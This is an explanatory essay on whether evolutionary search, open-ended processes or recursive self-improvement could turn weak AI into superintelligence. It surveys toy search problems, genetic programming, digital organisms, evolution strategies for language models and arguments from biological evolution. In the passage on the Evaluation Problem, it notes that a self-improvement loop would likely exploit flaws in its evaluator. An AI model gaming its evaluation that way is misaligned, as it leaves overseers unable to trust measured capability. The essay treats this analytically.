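# Can evolutionary search or open-ended self-improvement lead from less capable AI to superintelligence?

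## The question and its terms

Evolutionary search and recursive self-improvement are two proposed ways of turning a much less capable AI into a very capable one. Both make changes, find out which ones helped, keep those, and repeat from the result many times. Natural selection works roughly like this, without any foresight, and it produced the human brain. So it is reasonable to ask whether a similar process on computers could produce superintelligence from a weak AI system, or from no AI at all. But natural selection took billions of years. A process that needs more computation than anyone can buy, or that runs out of improvements near the human level, would not reach superintelligence.

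Superintelligence here means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some definitions are more specific. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Both definitions exclude DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but can do nothing else, and a process that stops improving at the level of a good human researcher.

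### A hidden string of 100 bits

Evolutionary search repeatedly makes varied copies of candidates, scores them and keeps some. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy and alter, such as a string of symbols, a program or the wiring plan of a neural network. The evaluator, also called the fitness function in evolutionary computation, is the test that scores a candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a proof checker, a suite of software tests, an AI model acting as judge and a human rater as evaluators. The fitness landscape is the way scores vary across the possible candidates. If height represents score, small upward steps can lead to the top of a smooth hill, but a flat plain with a single spike has no slope to follow.

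A toy problem shows how much this matters. Suppose a computer has to find a hidden string of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, so random guessing needs about 10³⁰ tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that would take some 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

One of the simplest evolutionary searches has one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, so that one bit changes on average. If the copy scores at least as well as the original, the search keeps the copy; otherwise it keeps the original. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) derives the expected number of steps to get every bit right when the score is the number of correct bits. It is close to e·n·ln n − 1.89n, or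 about 1,070 steps for 100 bits.

This is because correcting any wrong bit is a gain. If s bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is at least s/(e·n), so the expected wait for the next gain is at most e·n/s steps. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this to prove that the expected total number of steps grows no faster than n log n. Even on this ideal slope, gains take longer to find near the top. With 50 bits wrong, a typical start, the next gain takes at most five or six steps on average, while the last bit takes about 270, a quarter of the whole search.

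If the evaluator instead gives one point for the complete string and nothing for any other, all wrong strings score the same, so the loop accepts every change and wanders at random. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (Doerr and Kelley, 2024) analyses this case for a nearly identical loop, which flips exactly one randomly chosen bit each time. Its exact formula again gives about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps for 100 bits. This is about one per cent more than fresh guesses would take, because a wandering search keeps returning to strings it has already tried.

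A less strict evaluator makes the search far shorter, even if it still gives no partial credit. If it passes any string with at most ten wrong bits, the same formula gives a little under 10¹⁷ steps, or about three years at a billion steps a second. If it allows up to twenty wrong bits, the search takes about four seconds.

Scores can also lead the search away from the target. Hwang and colleagues mention functions on which the one-parent loop needs on the order of nⁿ steps, far more than trying every string in turn. One such function gives higher scores to strings with more wrong bits, except that the hidden string itself scores highest. The loop then climbs to the string with every bit wrong, where it can reach the target only by flipping all 100 bits at once, which has a chance of 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

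In all these cases the target is equally simple and the search method hardly changes. Whether simple search works depends on the landscape and the evaluator, and no realistic amount of extra computing power makes up for a bad landscape or evaluator.

In the easy case, the evaluator counts correct bits, so it must already contain the answer. Nobody has such an evaluator for intelligence. To evolve a superintelligence, researchers would need a test that can tell a slightly more capable system from a slightly less capable one at every level up to superintelligence, and they would need it without knowing what the final system looks like. The papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed already face a version of this problem. Training a model on its own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but works less well where it can't.

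### Processes with no end point

The search for the hidden string ends when the string is found, whereas an open-ended process keeps producing things that are both new and useful for further progress. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally using an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for every t and T, some later artifact T′ is even harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always reduces the error, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T.

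Their counterexample is a television showing random static. An observer soon learns the statistics of static, and after that nothing on the screen is new. Switching constantly between arbitrary channels provides plenty of novelty, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

By this definition, AlphaGo's training was open-ended to a human observer, but only within Go. Another example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a space of 25 billion variants of simulated tasks. It kept showing new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. But their definition measures predictability, and a process could keep surprising its observers in learnable ways without becoming more capable, so the working definition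 must also include usefulness for further progress.

### Good's argument

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for its power in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. If this step were repeated, Good wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any recursive self-improvement that speeds up until the systems it produces far surpass human intelligence.

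Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superintelligent. He thought that designing it would take a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought, and gave no reason to think that a weak system could reach that level by itself. Chalmers wrote that in principle the path "need not start at the human level", because any system that can build a significantly better one, which can do the same in turn, would eventually lead to superintelligence. But he thought it was not obvious that systems less intelligent than humans have this ability. The argument also needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could fail if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

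Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and many other AI companies are now pursuing recursive self-improvement, but definitions of the term differ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it very broadly, to anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company adds, "We are not there yet." A laboratory could therefore be practising recursive self-improvement under the broadest definition and still be some distance from it under the strictest.

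*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests judging self-improvement by whether the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, which is a more useful criterion than the degree of autonomy. AI that writes most of a company's code meets this criterion only if the resulting models are also better at improving models. The cycle can involve a whole organisation of people, AI agents and automated tests, or just a single program rewriting its own code.

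### Three routes that people confuse

One route is to repeat natural selection on computers. Programmers would simulate a world, fill it with simple organisms that reproduce and compete, and wait for intelligence to appear. This needs no AI at the start. Something like it has already worked once, when evolution produced human intelligence, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think that people can produce human-level AI too. The obvious worry is how much computing it would take.

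Using evolutionary search as an engineering tool is much more modest. An engineer picks a problem, writes an evaluator for it, and usually starts from a program that already works. Genewein and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the changes, has found faster matrix-multiplication algorithms and better chip circuits in this way. A better algorithm or circuit need not improve the system's ability to search, so the next search may start with the same abilities as the last.

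When an AI system redesigns itself, the system making the improvements is also the one being improved. It may also have some idea of why a change should help, so its changes need not be blind. Current AI agents have two parts that can be changed, the base model and the scaffold. The base model is the trained neural network inside the agent, defined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the base model.

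Evidence for one of these routes only partly applies to the others. The human brain shows that blind variation and selection can produce general intelligence, given a planet and enough time, but it is weak evidence that a language model can find improvements to itself. AlphaEvolve's successes show that search works where the evaluator is exact, but they are far from showing that selection could build a mind from nothing. The routes can also merge. Chen and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve's algorithms feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI, which makes this engineering tool a small part of a self-improvement loop.

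### What a plausible route would require

Evolutionary search or open-ended self-improvement is a plausible way to superintelligence only if a route from less capable AI exists, is feasible with the available resources, and continues past the human level.

A route exists only if a chain of improvements connects the starting system to superintelligence, where each improvement can be reached from the one before and detected by the evaluator. Superintelligence could be physically possible without such a route, just as the hidden string exists under the all-or-nothing score even though getting closer to it doesn't raise the score.

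The resources a search needs matter because almost any method works if they are unlimited. Even random guessing will find the 100 bits eventually. A search uses resources both to make candidates and to test them, and testing may be harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues observe that even AI researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and that better chips still have to be manufactured.

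Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Chalmers expected artificial evolution to be extendible because, once it had produced a human-level AI, researchers could improve the algorithm and run it for longer. This conclusion seems premature because so much depends on the evaluator. If humans score the candidates, the scores become unreliable at about the point where the candidates become more intelligent than the judges. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level in a way that scales quickly, and a self-improvement loop is likely to exploit the flaws in whatever measure it uses. They leave open whether this would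 stop progress or only slow it.

A process that made steady gains for decades and ended in superintelligence would meet all the requirements, so an intelligence explosion is not necessary.

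## Evolving programs, creatures and neural networks, 1958–2022

Researchers have tried to evolve computer programs since the 1950s, and their results show fairly clearly where simple variation and selection works and where it fails. In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg described a procedure for gradually improving a program without giving the computer a method for the task. The procedure kept two candidate instructions for each of the program's 64 positions, ran many combinations, and gradually favored whichever candidate occurred more often in successful runs.

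Friedberg reported only limited success. The first correct run came after several hundred thousand errors, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the procedure took about a thousand times longer than trying programs at random. Part of the trouble was that changing one instruction usually had no effect on the result and occasionally had a very large one, so small changes gave the search almost no guidance.

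Harder tasks looked hopeless. If a program has to do two tasks of this kind and gets credit only when it does both, the probabilities of success are multiplied together, so the search takes several hundred thousand times as long as it would for one task. With separate credit for each task, it would take only about twice as long. By the 1970s many AI researchers thought random changes to instructions could produce programs, but only extremely slowly. Later systems such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko used rules of thumb to choose their changes.

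John Koza's genetic programming, which became popular in the 1990s, kept the random changes but made them larger. It represents a program as a tree of operations. In the tree for (x + 3) × y, for example, multiplication is at the top, with the sum on one branch and y on the other. The computer scores a population of these trees on example problems, picks parents, favouring high scorers, and swaps random branches between them. The result is always a valid program, and a useful piece can move from one program to another intact. The user still has to supply the operations, the examples and the scoring method.

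In 2010 Koza listed at least 76 results that matched or beat human designs. Most were designs such as electronic circuits and antennas, which a simulator can score precisely. One run on a 1,000-node machine produced two patentable inventions in 28.8 days, about nine times the length of the group's average run. But the method did not scale up to ordinary software. Yampolskiy's *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes a 2009 review by John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, which found that most work in the field evolved formulas without loops or memory, and that loops in evolved programs were never nested more than two deep.

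### Digital organisms

Other researchers wanted to see what evolution would do without a goal set by a programmer. The ecologist Thomas Ray thought that selection by a fixed score could never be as creative as natural selection. Around 1990 he built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held programs that copied themselves. It started with a single program of 80 instructions. Copying errors produced variants, and when the memory filled up, the system removed the oldest and most faulty programs. Tierra did not score the programs; those that made more copies of themselves became more common.

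Parasites soon appeared, which were programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the copying code and used a neighbour's instead. Resistant hosts then spread, followed by programs that exploited the parasites, though Ray had designed none of this. Selection also favoured shorter programs because they took less time to copy, and one lineage ended with a complete self-copier of only 22 instructions. Tierra produced a surprising variety of ways to copy a program but little else. Adami (1995), in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*, found that Tierra populations learned in sudden jumps, at a rate that depended on settings such as the mutation rate and the population size.

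In 1994 Karl Sims returned to explicit scores, using them to evolve simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genome was a graph that described both its body and the circuits controlling its muscles, so body and behaviour evolved together. Sims scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer, and it produced paddlers, hoppers and snake-like swimmers that nobody had designed. In another experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, so the test became harder as the opponents improved. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, later used the same idea with much more success. But Sims's creatures improved only at the task being scored, because nothing rewarded them for doing anything else. A swimming run usually settled on one body plan and refined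 it.

The most informative experiment of this kind used Avida, a descendant of Tierra that rewards its organisms for performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether a complex function could evolve through simpler ones. They started with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Organisms could read 32-bit strings, and if one output the correct result of any of nine logic functions, the system ran its program faster, so it reproduced sooner. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. The only logic instruction available was NAND ("not both"), and EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

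The reward roughly followed the difficulty. The simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward:

| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 23 of 50 | 46% |
| Six or seven | 124 of 360 | 34% |
| None | 0 of 50 | 0% |

No particular simpler function was necessary, since EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out rewards for one or two simpler functions. But it never evolved when only EQU was rewarded, even though the programs in those populations stayed shorter and reproduced faster, so more genomes were tested on average. Rewarding only EQU is an all-or-nothing score like the one in the hidden-string problem, but in a system with real programs and thousands of generations.

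Lenski and colleagues could also trace every mutation that led to EQU. In one population, it appeared at the 111th change in the line of descent. Of those changes, 45 had raised fitness, 48 had made no difference and 18 had lowered it. The mutation just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to do NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation, EQU disappeared. So a search that rejects every mutation that lowers fitness, like the one-parent loop in the hidden-string problem, would have missed this path. EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and simpler functions already used 22 of those 35.

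Avida shows that blind variation can build something fairly complex, but it also shows how much the designers contributed. They chose the nine functions and set the reward for each, and the simpler functions happened to be steps toward the harder ones. In the population that the researchers traced, the organisms could eventually perform all nine. After that, the environment had no new functions to reward, and the organisms could improve only by copying themselves faster.

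### Why the novelty ran out

Open-endedness research grew out of this problem. Yu, Gong and colleagues recount in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) that it began in artificial life as an attempt to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution on a computer. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. An organism must do something non-trivial before it may reproduce. New organisms must create new ways of meeting that requirement, as trees do for the animals that live in them. Organisms must decide for themselves how they interact with the world, and there must be no cap on their size and complexity. Avida clearly fails the second condition because its list of rewarded tasks is fixed. Tierra's parasites met it for a while, since each new type created an opportunity for another, but copying was the only way to survive.

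A score can also prevent novelty by rewarding steps in the wrong direction. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where heading straight for the exit led into dead ends. When they scored robots by their final distance from the exit, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs solved it. This is strong evidence that an objective can mislead a search, but a maze has few places to end up. In the space of all programs, almost everything new is useless, so a search that rewarded only novelty would make little progress.

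Yampolskiy's test for success was whether evolution had produced, from scratch and without human help, a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He found no example. One 2017 system, described in its paper's title as creating software autonomously, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

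Yampolskiy considered several explanations and favoured the one that computers were too slow. He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all programmed the algorithm badly. He also doubted that the simulated environments were too simple, since the internet and large virtual worlds are very complex. Two other possibilities were that the algorithms left out some important part of natural evolution, or that software was impossible to reach by small improvements. Darwin's theory might also be incomplete, but he considered this an extraordinary claim, to be considered only after ruling out everything else.

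Yampolskiy gives two explanations that predict different results. He blames a lack of computing power, but he also writes that evolution fails because working programs are scattered through a very large and discontinuous space. If computing power were the main obstacle, larger runs should keep producing better programs, whereas they should soon stop doing so if the obstacle is the structure of the space. The Avida experiments point to the second explanation. They all used the same language and starting organism, and the outcome depended on whether intermediate steps were rewarded. For the same reason, the complexity of the internet is a poor answer to the worry about environments, since a complex environment helps only if it rewards organisms for partial progress.

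He also argues that if software could not evolve, the accepted explanation of the origin of species would have to be wrong, because animals are solutions to problems just as programs are. This does not follow, because genomes may tolerate random changes better than code does, as Woodward and Bai believed. The designers of Tierra and Avida evidently saw that random changes easily break code. In both systems a jump instruction looks for a matching pattern instead of a numbered address, because a program with numbered addresses breaks much more easily when a mutation inserts or deletes a line.

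So the failures probably have more than one cause. A better encoding, a reward for partial progress and more computing power can each partly make up for a lack of the others. The record is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to start from random programs and wait. Even AlphaEvolve would not pass Yampolskiy's test, because it does not start from scratch.

### Random changes against exact derivatives

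Neural networks are easier to evolve than programs in one important respect. A slight change to a network's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on, usually changes that behaviour only slightly. The landscape therefore has slopes, but the uphill direction is hard to find when there are millions or billions of parameters.

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that do this with random perturbations. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used at OpenAI works as follows. Call the current parameters θ. The computer makes n copies of the network and adds a different random vector, σε, to the parameters of each one. Every entry of ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. Each copy i then attempts the task and gets a score Fᵢ. The new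 parameters are

θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ),

where α sets the length of the step. Perturbations with high scores count for more in the sum, so the average tends to point uphill. With infinitely many copies it would give exactly the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, of a slightly blurred version of the score.

With a finite number of copies the estimate is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of parameters. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work this out for a landscape that is a uniform slope, with scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only one direction, straight uphill, affects the score. Let u be the component of a perturbation in that direction. The rescaled score is u, so each copy contributes u × u to the uphill part of the sum. The average of u² is 1, so the expected uphill step is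 α, however many parameters there are.

Each perturbation also has components in the other d − 1 directions, where d is the number of parameters. These components are unrelated to the score, but the sum still includes them. Averaging over N copies shrinks them to a typical combined length of α√((d − 1)/N). For a billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part of the step is about 5,800 times as long as the useful part. Making the two equally long would take about a billion copies.

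Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, finds the slope without random trials. It runs the network forwards to get a score, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to get the derivative of that score for every parameter at once. According to Salimans and colleagues, leaving out the backward pass saves about two-thirds of the computation. Computing all the derivatives therefore takes about as much computation as three forward runs, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. Testing the parameters one at a time would take a forward run for each.

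This is the main reason neural networks have been trained by gradient descent rather than evolution. But backpropagation needs a score that it can differentiate, and it can't differentiate the final score of a video game. Reinforcement learning usually gets around this by letting the network choose its actions partly at random and making the actions that led to good results more likely. Like evolution strategies, this gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Its noise grows with the number of actions in an episode, while the noise in evolution strategies does not, so evolution strategies do relatively well when episodes are long and rewards come late.

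With about the same amount of computation, the 2017 method beat a leading gradient-based method on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on 28. It needed three to ten times as much data to match that method. Its great advantage was that many computers could easily share the work. If they all generate the same random numbers, they only have to send each other scores. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

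### Evolution strategies on large language models

Evolution strategies can work on language models with billions of parameters, at least when the models are already trained, although the noise formula suggests they should be useless at that scale. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each step used only 30 perturbed copies of the model, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks.

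Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies, but never exceeded 0.5 per cent with GRPO. On mathematics problems, however, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO improved accuracy more when a model had only one attempt. Evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and only one had to be right. In the easier of two training set-ups, GRPO left models worse than they had started on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons.

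Thirty copies suffice despite the noise because changing a trained model in most directions hardly affects its score. Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example in 2017. If a linear model receives every input twice, it has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder, and with rescaled settings evolution strategies behave exactly as before. The difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and others that fine-tuning landscapes curve in relatively few directions. Ba and colleagues even found that larger models need fewer copies.

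Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and compared each of the 30 randomly perturbed copies with its parent. Partway through training, practically all the copies were worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. In a space with so many dimensions, all random perturbations are almost equally long, so they do roughly the same amount of damage. The differences between the copies' scores still show which directions are better, and averaging cancels much of the rest. With smaller perturbations, some copies did beat the parent, but training made less progress.

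A method that depends on good offspring fails under these conditions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared evolution strategies with a genetic algorithm, which keeps only its best children, on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters and many small bumps. Once 32 or more of the parameters affected the score, the genetic algorithm never found the main peak, because even its best child was worse than the parent. Evolution strategies found it in all 24 runs with as many as 64 relevant parameters. They succeed here because they estimate a slope and don't need any individual to survive, so they resemble natural selection only loosely.

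Starting from an untrained network takes much more computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds each large table of random changes from two thin ones. This makes running a large population on a billion-parameter model about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simple model this approximation adds less than 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance at a typical layer width.

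Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors, raising its accuracy on the 2025 edition of a hard mathematics competition from 7 to 33 per cent. They also trained a small language model from scratch, using 1,048,576 copies of it per step. This model predicted text slightly better than a network of similar size trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size (an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58). But its training took about 180 times as many processor-hours, the backpropagation run used a very basic form of gradient descent, and the two networks were of different types. With only two copies per step, the result was far worse.

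So evolution strategies can adjust a network that has already learned most of the relevant abilities through gradient descent. They could still matter for systems that backpropagation cannot handle, such as a language model combined with ordinary software. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies may be necessary for superintelligence, because they need only a final result and no human guidance about the steps. This seems too strong, since GRPO can also learn from final results alone.

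Researchers also disagree about whether training with evolution strategies erodes a model's other skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models lost earlier skills and that their parameters moved about a thousand times further than with GRPO. Ba and colleagues blame overfitting to small training sets, and found that other skills mostly survived under suitable settings. A self-improvement loop would have to repeat such training many times, so even small losses could add up.

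### Evolving the learning method and the environment

A search that only adjusts parameters leaves humans to design the learning algorithm. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to evolve the algorithm as well. Their search started from empty programs and built them up from 65 basic mathematical operations, such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. It tested each program on small image-classification tasks and replaced the oldest programs with copies of good ones, mutated by inserting, deleting or altering instructions at random.

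The search found linear models, and then two-layer neural networks that learn by backpropagation. Later it added refinements that researchers had also invented, including normalising gradients and averaging the parameters over time. The best algorithm was about 84 per cent accurate at telling pairs of image categories apart, compared with 82 per cent for a standard two-layer network. Random search could not have done this, because even for trivial tasks acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10¹².

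The "Zero" in AutoML-Zero is a slight exaggeration. The designers divided every program into three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning, and they wrote the outer loop that shows the program an example, asks for a prediction and then reveals the answer. They provided ready-made vectors and matrices, chose the tasks, and used accuracy on unseen images as the score. To reduce the computation needed, they had the search skip programs equivalent to earlier ones and abandon weak candidates early. The language had no loops of its own, so programs could not express much of modern deep learning. AutoML-Zero is still the best evidence in this period that evolution can find a general learning method from very simple parts. It found roughly the basic neural network of the 1980s with some later improvements, but none of its discoveries improved the search itself.

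POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley presented in 2019, evolves the problems instead. It begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. Every so often it randomly changes old courses to make new ones, which may have wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, which improves by evolution strategies. POET also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

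These transfers were important. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. A copy of it went to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them, and when it returned to the flat ground it walked better than before. Training directly on POET's hardest courses failed, and so did training on a planned sequence of gradually harder versions of the same course. Walkers therefore often learned skills through problems that nobody would have chosen as preparation, much as EQU sometimes depended on a harmful mutation.

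POET generates its own intermediate tasks, which Avida's designers had to create by hand. But it could combine only a few types of obstacle, and a run of about ten days on 256 processor cores produced only better walkers. An improved version from 2020 could generate much more varied terrain and kept producing new, solvable courses for longer than the original. This suggests that POET was limited partly by the way it described its environments. But walking over more varied terrain with the same body still doesn't require language or mathematics.

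### From evolving parts to evolving the whole

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune proposed combining such methods as an alternative to the manual approach, in which researchers find the building blocks of general AI one by one and then work out how to put them together. Putting them together could be extremely difficult if there are hundreds. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn how to produce general AI by itself. It would have to search for the network's architecture and learning algorithm, and generate effective learning environments. AutoML-Zero is a small example of searching for a learning algorithm, and POET of generating environments.

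Like Chalmers, Clune relies mainly on the fact that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence once. He also points out that learned parts of AI systems have often replaced hand-designed ones, such as image features. He accepts that copying evolution in full would take far too much computation, but hopes researchers can find shortcuts. The trend toward learned parts is real, but the learned features came from gradient descent on large amounts of data. The trend is weaker evidence for the outermost loop, which invents environments, because no data set or formula defines a good environment.

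By 2024 the proposal had come to include large language models. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who define open-endedness by novelty and learnability, argue that it is essential to any superhuman AI. They reason that a model trained on a fixed collection of human writing will eventually have nothing new to offer. To go beyond human knowledge, a system has to keep making discoveries that people did not expect but can still learn from. Their paper proposes combining language models with open-ended search through reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation, and evolutionary algorithms.

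Language models might help with the two problems that stopped earlier systems. A model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that usually leave a program working, and one trained on what people write about can roughly judge whether a new task is interesting or just different. Neither ability was available to Ray or Koza. Both come from human data, so it is uncertain how reliable they are beyond the human level.

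If superhuman AI means a system that can keep making discoveries, then open-endedness is "essential" to it almost by definition. It does not follow that an open-ended process is the way to build such a system, or that the process would produce general intelligence rather than endless new walking courses.

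## Biological evolution as evidence, 1976–2025

None of the programs, creatures or networks that researchers evolved came near general intelligence. The main reason to think that evolution on a computer could produce it is that natural selection already has. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) admitted that human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever" after thirty years of effort, but he was optimistic, partly because of evolution. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) is the most careful study of this argument. It quotes another passage from 1976, in which Moravec wrote that birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and that animals show the same for intelligence.

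Moravec also estimated, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had during evolution. But *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The existence of brains shows that a working design is possible, but researchers still have to find one.

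Chalmers gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, probably within centuries. He reasoned that people should be much faster because they have foresight and evolution had none. He acknowledged that critics could say evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck, and suggested excluding extraordinary luck by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. But someone then has to show that evolution didn't need such luck.

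### Two arguments from one fact

Shulman and Bostrom point out that people draw two different arguments from the same fact. Both begin with these premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.

"Non-hard" here means that an unbroken series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence.

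Their "argument from problem difficulty" then adds two more premises. The first is that if the problem is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. The second is that if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably solve it before too long. The argument does not specify what method the engineers will use.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, as much selection as our ancestors went through. Programmers could then evolve human-level intelligence without understanding how it works, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone would have the computing power this requires.

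The argument from problem difficulty is weakest where it infers what engineers can do from what evolution did. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution as an upper bound on the problem's difficulty for engineers. Random mutation explores only nearby improvements, whereas people can plan and use theory, and they have managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. But evolution had far more time and far larger populations. Shulman and Bostrom add that confidence in engineers must rest on something other than evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were too hard for evolution. The argument therefore matters most to people who are only moderately confident.

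### Why one success proves so little

Both arguments assume that intelligence is not hard to evolve, but the fact that it evolved in humans may not be evidence for this. Suppose that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever develops human-level intelligence. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so even one success would be likely only if the whole universe were vastly larger. In a universe that large, intelligence would evolve on some planets, and their inhabitants would look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were easy to evolve.

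Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. We would not expect to find sonar on Earth if it were extremely hard to evolve, so its presence in bats is good evidence that it isn't that hard. Intelligence on Earth is not the same kind of evidence, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

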